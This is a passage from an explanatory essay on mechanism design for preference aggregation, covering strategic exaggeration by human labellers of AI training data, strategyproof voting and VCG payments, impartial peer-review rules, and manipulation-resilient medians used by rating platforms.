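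The first term has a more basic problem, which is that the gap it covers may not vanish in a large group. This is the gap between the median of the labellers' weights, which the algorithm uses, and their average, which determines total welfare. According to the lemma behind the term, the gap vanishes as the group grows, which is true if the weights are spread symmetrically. But suppose 60% of labellers give a feature a weight of 1 and 40% give it −2. The median is 1 and the average is −0.2, however many labellers there are. The algorithm therefore maximises the feature, although minimising it would give the highest total welfare.

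### Exaggerating by being consistent

*Algorithmic Impact* looks at what the finished AI does, leaving aside how to estimate preferences from limited data. It treats deployment as a long series of queries, each a choice between two responses. If $\alpha_z$ is the difference between the two responses' features on query $z$, and $p_z$ is the chance that the AI gives the first one, the AI's impact is

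$$\psi = \text{average over queries of } \left(p_z - \tfrac12\right)\alpha_z$$

A person with weights $\theta_n$ gains $\theta_n \cdot \psi$ compared with an AI that flips a coin, so the vector $\psi$ contains everything about the AI that affects anyone's welfare. The possible values of $\psi$ form a convex set with flat faces, and designing a training method means choosing a point in that set.

If labellers see the same mix of queries as users do, an AI trained by ordinary pooled training has the same impact as one that answers each query by picking a labeller at random and copying their choice. A labeller who supplies 1% of the labels on every query therefore controls 1% of the impact, whatever the others do.

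Labellers always gain by exaggerating their preferences. Someone who prefers A to B by 1 on the Bradley–Terry scale picks A 73% of the time if they answer honestly. If they act as though the difference were 2, they pick A 88% of the time, and at 5 they pick it 99.3% of the time. Each increase moves their contribution to the AI further towards the response they prefer. No amount of exaggeration is optimal, because a larger one always does slightly better.

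Labellers can exaggerate their preferences by giving the same answer every time, which also looks like careful work. In a data set on kidney allocation that the paper uses, people who saw a question twice changed their answer 6.9% of the time. A respondent who decided to stick to their first answer would gain influence over a model trained on the data, and their labels would look the same as those of a person with firm views. Kleine Buening and colleagues define lying as answering from invented preferences, partly to keep it separate from the correction of random slips, but this kind of exaggeration makes the two hard to separate.

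### Voting query by query

When every labeller answers with complete consistency, nobody can exaggerate the strength of their preferences any further. The paper builds a family of strategyproof methods on this idea. For each query, the developer records only which response each person prefers, as $+1$ or $-1$, and combines these records using a rule whose outcome never moves towards a response when somebody switches away from it. Two such rules are taking a majority vote and copying a randomly chosen person.

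In the proof, a person's welfare is a sum with one term for each query, and their vote on a query affects only that query's term. Because the rule is monotone, voting for the preferred response makes the term as large as that person can make it. If the rule were not monotone, an honest vote might lower the term, and the proof would fail.

Copying a random person's vote is strictly responsive, since each vote changes the AI's chance of giving a response. It is still strategyproof because nobody can exaggerate a vote, as in a majority vote between two options, and these labellers always want their preferred response to be as likely as possible.

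Pooled training can be either a Borda count, which rewards lying, or a strategyproof vote, depending on what the developer does with the scores. The nine judges' lie, for example, raises the chance that the AI picks A over B from 46% to 50%, but lowers the chance that it picks A over C from 78% to 74%. It also makes the AI pick C over B more often, which the judges dislike. If the AI faces all three choices equally often and picks each response with its Bradley–Terry probability, the lie leaves the judges worse off. If the developer instead trains the AI to give only the response with the highest reward, only A's narrow lead over B matters, and the lie helps them. The strategyproof version is less realistic because developers train for high reward.

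### What the vote leaves out

Suppose nine people prefer A by 1 each and a tenth prefers B by 20. A majority vote picks A, although the group would gain more from B. A method that counts strength of preference can't rely on people's own reports of it, because then everyone would claim to care as much as the tenth person.

The paper proves that this loss has no upper bound under random copying. In the proof's example, one person and everybody else have opposite interests in one feature, and everyone has a slight interest in a second feature. The opposing interests cancel in the total, so the best policy serves the shared interest in the second feature. But a randomly drawn person cares almost entirely about the first feature, so copying them does almost nothing for the second.

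In data from real people, the loss was large but far from total. The table shows the share of the best possible welfare that random copying loses. The majority margin is the average gap between the two sides' shares on a query, so 0.66 means a split of 83% to 17%.

| Data | Majority margin | Welfare lost |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 0.66 | 15.7% |
| Language-model responses | 0.60 | 26.0% |
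| Food donations | 0.52 | 31.0% |
| Trolley problems | 0.41 | 41.8% |

These figures probably overstate the loss from ignoring how strongly people care. Even if everybody cared equally, copying a random person would sometimes follow the minority. A majority vote on each query avoids that and is also strategyproof, but the paper gives no figures for it. The trolley result also rests on weak estimates. The fitted preferences predicted new choices correctly only 60% of the time, and their log loss, which penalises confident mistakes, was 1.005, worse than the 0.693 from giving both options a 50% chance every time. Noise in the estimates can look like disagreement between people.

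The $1/k$ result doesn't rule out these votes, because it concerns a choice among three or more responses, while each query here has only two and its outcome doesn't restrict the next. The two measures of loss aren't directly comparable either. *Algorithmic Impact* measures welfare relative to a coin flip, so the best possible total can be close to zero, and a method can fall well below $1/k$ of it. But strength of preference matters in both. With the compromise worth 0.99 to everybody, a random dictator goes wrong by ignoring how good their second choice is.

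### Charging people for their influence

A developer who wants to use the strength of people's preferences can charge a labeller whose report changes the outcome. Suppose nine labellers each value A over B by \$1, and a tenth values B over A by \$20. The developer picks B if the tenth labeller reports a strength above the others' combined \$9, and charges them \$9 if so. By reporting honestly, the tenth labeller gets B and gains \$11 after the charge. If they valued B over A by only \$5, they could still get B by exaggerating, but they would lose \$4 after paying the \$9.

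Roger Myerson's 1981 theorem on auctions covers such payments. As An and Du explain, when a single number describes each person's preferences, a monotone rule with threshold payments like this one makes honesty the best policy, whatever the others report. Monotonicity is also necessary. Let $x(v)$ be the chance that a person gets their way after reporting strength $v$, and $p(v)$ what they pay. For honesty to be best at both $v$ and $v'$, we need

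$$v\,x(v)-p(v) \ge v\,x(v')-p(v'), \qquad v'x(v')-p(v') \ge v'x(v)-p(v)$$

Adding the two inequalities and cancelling the payments leaves $(v'-v)(x(v')-x(v)) \ge 0$. No payment scheme can therefore make people report honestly under a rule where a higher report can lower the chance $x$.

Payments remove the conflict between honesty and strict responsiveness. Suppose strengths run from 0 to 1, and a person who reports $s$ gets their way with probability $s$ and pays $s^2/2$. Someone with true strength $v$ then gains $vs - s^2/2$, which is highest at $s = v$. Every change in the report changes the outcome and honesty is still best, which no rule for a single score could achieve without payments.

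Preferences over many features need a stronger condition, cyclic monotonicity, which Jean-Charles Rochet gave in 1987. It extends the inequality above from two possible reports to loops of any length. For any loop of possible preferences, the total value when each preference gets its own outcome must be at least as high as when each gets the next one's outcome. A rule that picks the outcome with the highest total reported value always meets this condition.

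The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism is the standard way to set payments for that rule. It charges people for the harm their reports do to everybody else, which is where the \$9 comes from. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (Landolt, Maddux et al., 2026) adapts VCG to people who can only compare options. Its example is an electricity grid that asks households to shift their heating or laundry. Few households could put a price on the inconvenience, but most could say which of two schedules they prefer.

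The grid operator asks each household for $K$ comparisons, chosen to be as informative as possible, and uses the Bradley–Terry formula to estimate the household's costs. It then picks the plan with the lowest total estimated cost and computes VCG payments from the same estimates. Landolt and colleagues prove that the most a household can gain by lying is bounded by an amount that shrinks like $d/\sqrt{K}$, so quadrupling the number of comparisons halves the bound. If all $N$ households are honest, the total cost exceeds the minimum by at most about $N$ times that amount. The proof doesn't require the options to form a box, because the payments already align each household's interests with the group's.

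Applying this to language models would be harder. The method infers how much people care from how consistently they choose, and it assumes that the operator knows how to convert consistency into strength of preference. Without that conversion rate, the operator could not tell a decisive person from one with a lot at stake. A labeller would also have to put a money value on what a model writes to strangers, and might owe the developer money for influencing the model. Kleine Buening and colleagues call payments "often impractical" and designed their median to work without them.

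When nobody can derive the right payments, a developer can train a neural network to set them and penalise it for any profit a simulated labeller can make by lying. An and Du warn that such a network can seem to prevent profitable lies during training but fail to do so later, because the search for the most profitable lie may not find it.

### Weighting labellers by their record

A platform can also reward labellers with influence. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026) considers a navigation app that shows users two AI-written traffic reports and asks how likely each is to be the correct one. The app averages the users' answers, giving each user a weight. Road sensors later show which report was correct, and the app updates the weights.

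A poorly chosen update rule can reward users for misreporting their beliefs. In one of Hao and Duan's examples, a user gets a weight of 1 if their answer was within 0.2 of the truth, 0.5 if it was within 0.5, and 0 otherwise. A user who believes a report is 60% likely to be correct can expect a weight of 0.3 if they say 60%, but 0.6 if they say 80% or more.

Hao and Duan instead multiply each weight by $1 - \alpha \times (\text{squared error})$, where $\alpha$ is a small step size. If a user believes the probability is $p$ and reports $q$, the squared error they expect is

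$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = p(1-p) + (q-p)^2$$

which is smallest at $q = p$. A popular alternative called Hedge, which shrinks weights exponentially with the error, loses this property and rewards exaggeration. The median keeps people honest but never learns who is accurate, so its error stays above the best user's.

After $T$ rounds with $N$ users, Hao and Duan's rule has a total squared error at most $3\sqrt{T \ln N/2}$ above that of the best single user. With 50 users and weekly updates, this bound takes more than five years to fall to 0.25 per round, which is the squared error from always answering "50%". The rule may well do better than its bound, and in their experiments it came to rely mostly on the most accurate user.

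The method suits questions whose answers somebody can check, but no measurement can settle whether a reply was too blunt. It also covers only people who want a large weight for its own sake, while the labellers in Kleine Buening and colleagues' model want to change what the AI does. A labeller with that aim might answer traffic questions honestly for years, then use the resulting influence for a single lie.

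### Do real labellers do this?

None of these papers tests whether the people who label data for AI companies misreport to steer a model. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove what a strategic labeller could achieve. *Algorithmic Impact* uses thousands of real people's choices, but assumes they are all honest.

Hao and Duan cite two kinds of strategic reporting in other settings. Some weather forecasters overstate the chance of rain, which Hao and Duan interpret as an attempt to gain influence over a combined forecast. Many workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, give false answers to screening questions about their background or the devices they own in order to get access to better-paid tasks. These workers have no obvious interest in how their answers are used.

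Pay could still distort labels. Platforms often estimate a worker's reliability from how well their answers match other people's. Hao and Duan prove that workers can inflate this estimate by giving the answer they expect from the majority. A labeller with an unusual opinion would therefore have a reason to hide it, even if they didn't care what the model learned.

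## Raters who are themselves being rated

A labeller who misreports to steer a language model has a view about what the model should write. Raters in peer assessment have a motive to lie even without such a view, because they compete with the people they rate and can move up by marking a rival down. For example, students grade each other's homework, and scientists review proposals that compete with their own for grants or telescope time.

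Suppose four people rate each other's work from 0 to 10, and the highest average wins a prize.

| Marks given by | Ada | Ben | Cal | Dee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | – | 8 | 6 | 5 |
| Ben | 7 | – | 6 | 5 |
| Cal | 8 | 9 | – | 4 |
| Dee | 6 | 6 | 5 | – |
| Average | 7.00 | 7.67 | 5.67 | 4.67 |

If everyone rates honestly, Ben wins and Ada comes second. If Ada gives Ben 4 instead of 8, his average falls to 6.33 and she wins, even though her marks don't count toward her own average. Switching to the median doesn't prevent this, because Ada cares about her rank and the same lie lowers Ben's median from 8 to 6, below her 7.

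### Impartiality

A peer assessment rule is impartial if a person's ratings of others cannot affect that person's own result. Write $f_i$ for the result of person $i$, which may be a position in a ranking or a chance of winning. The rule is impartial when

$$f_i(r_i, r_{-i}) = f_i(s_i, r_{-i})$$

for every person $i$, any two reports $r_i$ and $s_i$ they might give, and any reports $r_{-i}$ from the others. This is an equation, whereas the definition of strategyproofness is an inequality, because everyone wants to win whatever they think of the others. If one report gave Ada a better chance than another, she would gain by lying whenever her honest opinion was the less useful one. Computer scientists who study peer assessment often call this property strategyproofness too.

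Holzman and Moulin (2013), in *Impartial Nominations for a Prize*, distinguish a person's selfish stake in winning from their disinterested opinion about who should win if they don't. An impartial rule removes only the selfish reason to lie, because a rater's report can't affect their own result. For the same reason, honesty benefits the rater no more than any other report. Ada would still have a reason to lie if she wanted her friend Cal to win. A rule that is strategyproof over outcomes has to remove that reason too, so the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies to it. Impartial rules avoid the theorem because they are designed for people who care only about their own result.

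The difficulty comes from limiting the number of prizes. If everyone with an average of at least 6 won a prize, the ordinary average would be impartial, because Ada's marks don't enter her own average. It would also be strictly responsive, since every changed mark changes somebody's score. In their survey of peer assessment, Olckers and Walsh also conclude that flexibility in the number of prizes is crucial for designing impartial rules.

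### What an impartial rule cannot guarantee

Suppose people may approve of as many others as they like, and a fixed number of them must win. Alon, Fischer and colleagues (2009) prove in *Sum of Us* that every impartial rule without randomness sometimes picks only people with no approvals when someone else has one, even if all but one person must win.

An example with four people shows why. When nobody approves of anybody, at least one person, say Dee, goes without a prize. If the other three, Ada, Ben and Cal, each decide only whether to approve of Dee, there are eight possible sets of ballots. In seven of them, Dee is the only person with any approvals, so a reasonable rule must pick her. Ada's ballot can't affect whether Ada wins, so if she wins with one set of ballots, she also wins with the set that differs only in her own vote. She therefore wins in an even number of the eight cases,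 and so do Ben and Cal. Adding Dee's seven wins makes the total odd. But the rule awards the same number of prizes in all eight cases, so the total must be even.

That argument works only if people can abstain. Holzman and Moulin study the case where everyone must nominate exactly one other person for a single prize. They prove that no impartial rule can satisfy two mild conditions at once: a person whom everyone else nominates must win (positive unanimity), and a person whom nobody nominates must lose (negative unanimity).

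For four people, suppose such a rule existed, and assign the people to its four roles at random, so that it treats them alike.

1. Ada nominates Ben, Ben nominates Cal, Cal nominates Dee and Dee nominates Ada. Everyone's position is the same, so each wins with probability 1/4.
2. Cal switches to Ada. His own chance stays at 1/4, and Dee, whom nobody now nominates, can't win.
3. To find Ada's chance at this point, imagine that she switches to Cal. Ada and Cal then nominate each other, and each has one other supporter, so each wins with probability 1/2. Her switch can't have changed her own chance, so it was already 1/2.
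4. That leaves Ben with 1/4 before Ada's imagined switch.
5. Return to that point and let Ben switch to Ada. All three others now nominate her, but Ben keeps his chance of 1/4, so she wins only three times in four. Positive unanimity requires that she always win.

Holzman and Moulin's other impossibility result is that when ballots are anonymous, meaning that the winner depends only on how many nominations each person received, an impartial rule must always choose the same person, regardless of the votes. Intuitively, Ada's ballot can't affect whether she wins, and if all ballots count alike, nobody else's ballot can affect it either.

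One solution is to let the number of winners vary. *Impartial nomination correspondences* (Tamura and Ohseto, 2014) proposes a rule called plurality with runners-up. The person with the most nominations wins, but a runner-up who is one nomination behind and nominated the leader wins too. That runner-up could have tied for first place by nominating someone else, so letting them win anyway removes the incentive to do so.

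### Splitting people into groups

When the number of winners is fixed, the usual solution is a partition mechanism, which divides people into groups and judges each person by ratings from outside their own group. Alon and colleagues split people at random into two groups and choose half the winners from each. On average, half of the approvals for the best-supported people come from the other group, and taking a fixed number of winners from each group can lose up to half of those. The winners therefore have, on average, at least a quarter of the best possible set's approvals. With more groups, the guarantee approaches all of that set's approvals as the number of winners grows.

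For a single prize, Fischer and Klimm's *Optimal Impartial Selection* improves the guarantee to half of the highest number of nominations. No impartial rule can do better. If two people nominate only each other, one of them wins at most half the time. If that person withdraws their nomination, they become the only nominee, but an impartial rule can't change their chance of winning.

Holzman and Moulin show that a partition method can be monotone, meaning that an extra nomination never hurts the winner, without any randomness. People are divided into districts and each nominate one person. Anyone with a majority in their own district becomes a finalist, and the finalists then compete for nominations from non-finalists. Nobody can affect whether they themselves win. If no district produces a finalist, a person chosen in advance wins, even if nobody nominated them.

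*Strategyproof Peer Selection using Randomization, Partitioning, and Apportionment* (Aziz, Lev and colleagues, 2016) introduces a mechanism called Exact Dollar Partition, which uses the ratings to set how many prizes each group gets.

1. Split them into groups: Ada and Ben, Cal and Dee, Eve and Finn.
2. Each person divides one point among people outside their own group.
3. Add up each group's points and give it the same share of the prizes. This share may be a fraction.
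4. Round the shares to whole numbers at random, so that each group gets its share on average and the total is always two.
5. Within each group, give the prizes to the people with the most points.

| Points given by | Ada | Ben | Cal | Dee | Eve | Finn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | – | – | 0.8 | – | 0.2 | – |
| Ben | – | – | – | 0.8 | – | 0.2 |
| Cal | 0.8 | – | – | – | 0.2 | – |
| Dee | – | 0.1 | – | – | – | 0.9 |
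| Eve | 0.8 | – | 0.2 | – | – | – |
| Finn | – | 0.4 | – | 0.6 | – | – |
| Total | 1.6 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 0.4 | 1.1 |

The groups have 2.1, 2.4 and 1.5 points, so their shares of the two prizes are 0.7, 0.8 and 0.5. Ada therefore has a 70% chance of winning, Dee 80% and Finn 50%.

An ordinary rule would give the prizes to the two highest totals, Ada's and Dee's. Finn could then win by giving Dee only 0.2 and Ben 0.8, which would bring Dee down to 1.0, just below his own 1.1. Under Exact Dollar Partition, this lie doesn't help him, because his point always goes to the other two groups. His own group still has 1.5 points, and he still wins half the time.

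The mechanism is also monotone. If Eve gives her whole point to Ada, Ada's group rises to 2.3 points and her chance to about 77%. In general, extra points for Ada can't lower her group's total or her place within the group. In this example, the rule is also strictly responsive, because every change in how someone divides their point changes the other groups' chances. Strict responsiveness and honest reporting were incompatible for a single score, but impartiality is a weaker requirement than honest reporting. It still allows Finn to gain from lying if he wants Ada to win, since giving more to Ben raises Ada's chance from 70% to 83%.

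The ordinary rule always picks the two people with the most points, while Exact Dollar Partition picks that pair only half the time. This loss of accuracy is smaller in larger competitions. Aziz and colleagues simulated a pilot in which the US National Science Foundation asked applicants to review each other's proposals. With 130 proposals and 30 winners, Exact Dollar Partition picked about one more proposal from outside the true top group than the ordinary rule did on average, and two more in the worst case. The simulated reviewers agreed on what makes a good proposal, apart from random errors, and nobody manipulated the ordinary rule, so these figures measure the accuracy lost to impartiality under those conditions.

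As a remedy, the real pilot instead gave applicants bonus points if their rankings agreed with the consensus. Aziz and colleagues point out that this rewards guessing what others will say.

### Conference papers with several authors

Academic conferences are harder to divide, because one author may have several papers and each paper may have several authors. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *On Strategyproof Conference Peer Review*, draw a graph that links each reviewer to every paper they have a stake in. If the graph has separate parts with no links between them, a conference can sort those parts into two groups and have each group review the other's papers. It ranks each group's papers and interleaves the two rankings in a fixed pattern.

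They tried this on data from the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large machine-learning conference. In 2017, shared authors linked 133 of the 489 papers into one piece, and the rest fell into 252 smaller ones. Excusing 50 of the 1,417 authors from reviewing would have shrunk the largest piece to 18 papers. For the 911 papers of 2018, the division caused a drop of about 11% in a standard measure of how well reviewers' expertise fits their papers. Splitting the conference in half at random had almost the same effect, so the loss came from having fewer reviewers to choose from.

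Interleaving is another source of error, because it assumes that the two groups are about equally good. Xu and colleagues bound this error for the case where quality is unrelated to authorship and each group's own ranking is correct. For two equal groups and 911 papers, their formula allows a paper to land about 280 places from its true position, at 95% confidence. This guarantee is weak, although typical errors may be much smaller. As a share of the list, the bound shrinks with more papers, from about 30% for 911 papers to about 8% for the more than 19,000 that ICLR 2026 reviewed, according to *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (2025). But a larger field may also be harder to divide. The largest piece grew from 27% of the papers in 2017 to 30% in 2018.

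### Do people mark down their rivals?

In a laboratory experiment described in *Peer review and competition in the art exhibition game* (Balietti, Goldstone and Helbing, 2016), participants created artworks and reviewed each other's. There were 144 participants, according to Balietti's article in The Conversation, *Here’s how competition makes peer review more unfair*. Stronger competition made the work more innovative and diverse, but it also made reviews less fair and reduced agreement between reviewers. Times Higher Education reported that competing players marked down rivals, and that more rejections did not lead to better exhibited art. The average score decided the ranking, so a player who wanted only to rank high did best by giving everyone the lowest mark.

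That strategy is easy to spot, and it is impossible if people must submit rankings instead of scores. In *Catch Me if I Can*, Stelmakh, Shah and Singh (2020) studied how people manipulate rankings. They had 55 students play a game with 20 positions, in which each player ranked four others whose true quality they knew, and told them to manipulate their rankings to improve their own place. In the first round, half of the manipulators reversed the true order, which is no better than honesty on average. By the fourth round, 96% had found a strategy that works. They put their closest rivals at the bottom and harmless players, who were far above or below them, at the top.

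Stelmakh and colleagues used these rankings to try out a statistical test for manipulation, with the false alarm rate capped at 5%. For each reviewer, the test compares the final position of their own work with its expected position if they had ranked the others' work at random. It then repeats the calculation with authorship shuffled. If reviewers' rankings help their own work more than they would help other people's, the test reports manipulation.

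| Round | Detected, with true rankings for comparison | Detected, without them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | 17% |
| 2 | 57% | 2% |
| 3 | 87% | 16% |
| 4 | 100% | 1% |
| 5 | 9% | 8% |

In the first four rounds, the students played against honest computer players, and the test worked well when it had the true rankings. In the fifth they played each other, and the test detected little manipulation, which Stelmakh and colleagues attribute mainly to an unlucky assignment of players. Without the true rankings, which few platforms have, the test rarely detected anything, although nearly every student was manipulating. The test also assumes that honest opinions are unrelated to authorship, and a scientist who sincerely dislikes a rival method would violate that assumption. Because the students were told to cheat, the experiment shows how people manipulate rankings but not how often they would choose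 to.

Field data from astronomy are more reassuring. The ALMA telescope in Chile has each applicant team rank ten competing proposals. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026) summarises a study by Carpenter and Corvillón of 8,086 proposals and 80,814 reviews under this system. If competing applicants often marked down good proposals, their rankings should disagree more than those of expert panels. The typical spread in a proposal's ranks was 2.63, compared with 2.59 in a simulation based on panel members' independent scores and 2.40 for panels that had discussed the proposals. ALMA began hiding applicants' identities at the same time, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of competition, and it could also miss a small amount of sabotage.

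An applicant also gains little from sabotage when there are many competitors. *When Reviews Gate Access* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that removing a paper from the accepted list frees one place, but the saboteur can't choose who gets it. If 500 rejected papers are equally likely to move up and one of them is the saboteur's, the expected gain is 1/500 of an acceptance. A ring of ten such authors who care about each other's success gains ten times as much from the same lie. Impartiality doesn't prevent this, because it stops people from helping themselves but not their friends.

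Li and colleagues warn that new conference rules could strengthen reviewers' incentive to give competitors low scores. ICLR 2027 limits submissions per author and counts only people with accepted papers as qualified reviewers, so a low score can also keep a competitor out of the reviewer pool. In their simulations, reviewers sabotaged 10% of the time when everyone had the same submission limit and 61% of the time when the limit depended on past scores. The total quality of accepted papers fell by 1.5% in the first case and 13.5% in the second. The simulated reviewers chose whatever won them the most acceptances, so these figures measure the incentive and don't predict how scientists will behave.

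### Value models whose raters are also authors

The same conflict of interest exists on platforms that learn value models, but the remedy is harder to apply there. People who write Community Notes also rate other people's notes, a video maker can compare rivals' videos on Tournesol, and AI developers gain from votes on the leaderboards that rank their models.

A standard value model is not impartial, even if people can't rate their own work. In the earlier Bradley–Terry example, a vote for $a$ over $b$ also raised the score of $d$, which another rater had judged equal to $a$. The maker of $d$ could cast that vote to raise their own score without judging their own video, and the opposite vote would have lowered it. Under pooled training, a vote by the maker of $d$ has the same effect on $d$ as anyone else's, which is the situation in Holzman and Moulin's theorem on anonymous ballots.

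A platform could record who voted and use a partition, but it would need to know who has a stake in what. Conferences have lists of authors, whereas platforms often know only account names. A video maker with a second account may end up in both groups and be able to use one account to rate the other's rivals. Even a complete list of authors would leave out employees, fans and political allies. If the platform counted all of them, the graph of interests might no longer split into the separate pieces that Xu and colleagues' method requires.

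Partitioning also discards ratings that volunteer platforms can't easily replace. A conference can assign more reviewers to a paper, but volunteers choose what to rate, and some items get very few ratings. If there are two groups and each compares only the other group's videos, no comparison connects the two sets, so the Bradley–Terry model can't be used to determine which set is better. The platform would have to interleave the two sets in a fixed pattern, as Xu and colleagues do, even if one group made much better videos.

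A platform that holds each item to a fixed standard can compute each item's score only from ratings of that item, excluding the author's own. It then needs no partition, because marking down a rival doesn't affect the author's result. But the platform loses what a value model gains by learning from ratings of other items, and authors compete again as soon as it sorts the items by score.

That competition matters more when a rater has few close rivals. A video maker among thousands gains almost nothing by marking down one other video, and neither does an applicant for telescope time who marks down one other proposal. But a developer whose AI model is just behind the leader on a public leaderboard knows which rival to vote against.

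## Limiting how far one person can move a score

A platform can't remove every reason to lie, but it can limit what a lie achieves. Such a limit also works against malicious raters, whom no incentive will make honest. Allouah and colleagues define it by asking what happens when one rater disappears. Let $V_a(r)$ be the score of option $a$ when the raters report $r$, and $V_a(r_{-i})$ the score without rater $i$. The rule is $L$-Lipschitz resilient if

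$$\left|V_a(r) - V_a(r_{-i})\right| \le L$$

for every option, every rater and every set of reports. Ten attackers can then move a score by at most $10L$, even on an option that no honest person has rated.

Neither the mean nor the median gives this protection. Suppose raters report numbers from 0 to 10 and a video without ratings scores 0. Under either rule, the first person to rate a video can raise its score to 10. One person's influence on the mean shrinks as more people rate the video, but their influence on the median may not. If half the existing ratings are 0 and half are 10, the next rater can set the median to any value from 0 to 10. On this scale, neither rule meets the definition for any $L$ below 10, and if reports have no upper limit, neither meets it for any $L$.

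### The regularised median

Allouah and colleagues add a pull towards zero. Their quadratically regularised median is the value of $z$ that minimises

$$\frac{z^2}{2L} + \sum_{i=1}^{N} |z - r_i|$$

where the $r_i$ are the $N$ reports. Without the first term, this is the ordinary median. In the picture of ropes from before, each rater pulls the score towards their report with one unit of force, and a spring now pulls it back to zero with force $z/L$. The score settles where

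$$\frac{z}{L} = (\text{reports above } z) - (\text{reports below } z)$$

or on one of the reports, if the balance tips exactly there. A new rater adds at most one unit of force. The spring alone can absorb that within a distance of $L$, and the other ropes can only shorten the move, so the rule is $L$-Lipschitz resilient.

| Reports | Ordinary median | Regularised median, $L=1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 1 |
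| 10, 10 | 10 | 2 |
| 2, 3, 5, 6, 9 | 5 | 3 |
| Ten reports of 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 500 reports of 0, 501 of 10 | 10 | 1 |

The rule turns out to be an ordinary median with some extra votes. Suppose $k$ reports lie above the score and $N-k$ below it. The balance of forces gives $z = (2k-N)L$, which is one of the $N+1$ evenly spaced numbers

$$-NL,\; -(N-2)L,\; \dots,\; (N-2)L,\; NL.$$

Exactly $k$ of these numbers lie below $z$ and $N-k$ lie above it. Pooling them with the reports puts $N$ values below $z$ ($N-k$ reports and $k$ fixed numbers) and $N$ above it ($k$ reports and $N-k$ fixed numbers), so $z$ is the median of the pool.

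If the score instead equals one of the reports, with $k$ reports above it and $N-1-k$ below, the forces balance only when that report lies between two neighbouring fixed numbers, $(2k-N)L$ and $(2k+2-N)L$. Then $k+1$ fixed numbers lie below the score and $N-k$ above, so there are again $N$ reports and fixed numbers in total on each side. For the reports 2, 3, 5, 6 and 9, the fixed numbers are −5, −3, −1, 1, 3 and 5, and the median of all eleven numbers is 3.

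This makes the rule one of Moulin's generalised medians. For a fixed set of raters, it is therefore monotone, and a rater who wants the score as close as possible to their target cannot gain by misreporting. Neighbouring fixed votes are $2L$ apart, so changing one report moves the score by at most $2L$. A rater who cares about which of two videos ranks first may still gain by marking one down, but can lower its score by at most $2L$.

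Honest raters also have no reason to abstain, because adding a report at $t$ pulls the score towards $t$ and never past it. But this also gives a rater a reason to open a second account, since each account adds another unit of force. With $L=1$, one person with ten accounts can lift an unrated video to 10.

The drawback of the limit is that the rule counts a lack of ratings as evidence of mediocrity. A video that three people rate 10 scores 3, below a video that fifty people rate 5. A smaller $L$ gives more protection, but good new videos take longer to reach a high score.

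### A capped mean still rewards exaggeration

Allouah and colleagues also limit how far one person can move a mean. Their Lipschitz-robustified mean starts from a regularised median with limit $L/4$, clips any report more than $LN/4$ away from it to that distance, and averages the results. The permitted range widens as the number of raters, $N$, grows. If all reports lie between −10 and 10 and $L=1$, the rule returns the plain mean once 80 people have rated, yet no single person can move it by more than 1.

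Raters can still gain from mild exaggeration under the cap, as they can under any mean. With the same five targets, and $L=4$ to keep the numbers simple, the regularised median is 3 and the permitted distance is 5, so the rule counts the 9 as an 8 and returns 4.8. The rater at 6 can raise this to 5.2 by reporting 8. Reporting 10 would raise it no further, so resilience stops wild exaggeration here.

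### Putting raters on a common scale

Before taking a median, a platform has to convert each rater's private scale to a common one. This conversion has to use other people's scores, which gives attackers another way to manipulate the result. An attacker who disagrees with a rater could try to shrink the rater's scale until that rater's preferences hardly count.

Allouah and colleagues also designed an algorithm, Mehestan, to limit how far one person can move a score. In one of their examples, everybody agrees that four videos deserve −2, −1, 1 and 2, but half of the raters have scored only the first three and the other half only the last three, on different scales.

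| | Video 1 | Video 2 | Video 3 | Video 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half's reports | −3 | −2 | 0 | – |
| Second half's reports | – | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| First half, stretched | 0 | 1/3 | 1 | – |
| Second half, stretched | – | 0 | 2/3 | 1 |
| First half, shifted | −1/6 | 1/6 | 5/6 | – |
| Second half, shifted | – | 1/6 | 5/6 | 7/6 |

1. Mehestan stretches each rater's scores so that their lowest is 0 and their highest is 1. A median taken at this point could leave videos 1 and 2 tied at 0, although everyone who has scored both prefers video 2.
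2. It compares gaps. If two raters have both scored a pair of videos differently, the ratio of their gaps counts as a vote on how much to stretch one rater's scale. Here both halves put 2/3 between videos 2 and 3, so nothing changes. The capped mean combines the votes.
3. It compares levels. The second half scored videos 2 and 3 lower by 1/3, so the capped mean of these differences moves each half 1/6 towards the other.
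4. It takes the regularised median of the rescaled scores for each video.

The result has gaps of 1/3, 2/3 and 1/3, in the same proportions as the agreed scores. Mehestan gives each internal step a limit of $L/7$, and Allouah and colleagues prove that the errors then add up to no more than $L$. They also prove that it recovers a unanimous opinion if every pair of raters has some pair of options they both scored differently, and if the number of raters for each option is larger than

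$$\frac{8}{L}\left(\frac{\text{largest gap}}{\text{smallest gap}}\right)^2$$

with both gaps measured in the agreed scores. In the example this is $128/L$, or 1,280 raters per video at $L=0.1$. They leave open whether a better algorithm could need fewer.

In simulations, Mehestan worked with far fewer. Allouah and colleagues created 150 raters and 300 options, gave every honest rater the same opinion on a different scale, and had each rater score only a small share of the options. They also hid the best options from half the raters and the worst from the other half. The plain median failed to recover the true scores, while Mehestan recovered them well once raters had enough options in common. When ratings were very sparse, too few raters were comparable, so the median of individually stretched scores did better than Mehestan.

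The simulated attackers each scored every option, and all submitted the same random scores. Mehestan tolerated them much better with $L=0.1$ than with no limit, which let them distort everybody's scale. The limit reduced accuracy only slightly when there were no attackers. These tests favor the algorithm, though, because honest raters never disagreed and the attackers didn't choose their scores to do as much harm as possible.

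Allouah and colleagues leave open whether Mehestan is strategyproof. The last step rewards honesty only if the scales are already fixed, but raters can shift them. A rater who wants video 4 to score higher can inflate their scores for videos 2 and 3. This shifts other people's scales upwards, so those people appear to think more highly of video 4. The limit $L$ keeps the gain small but doesn't remove it.

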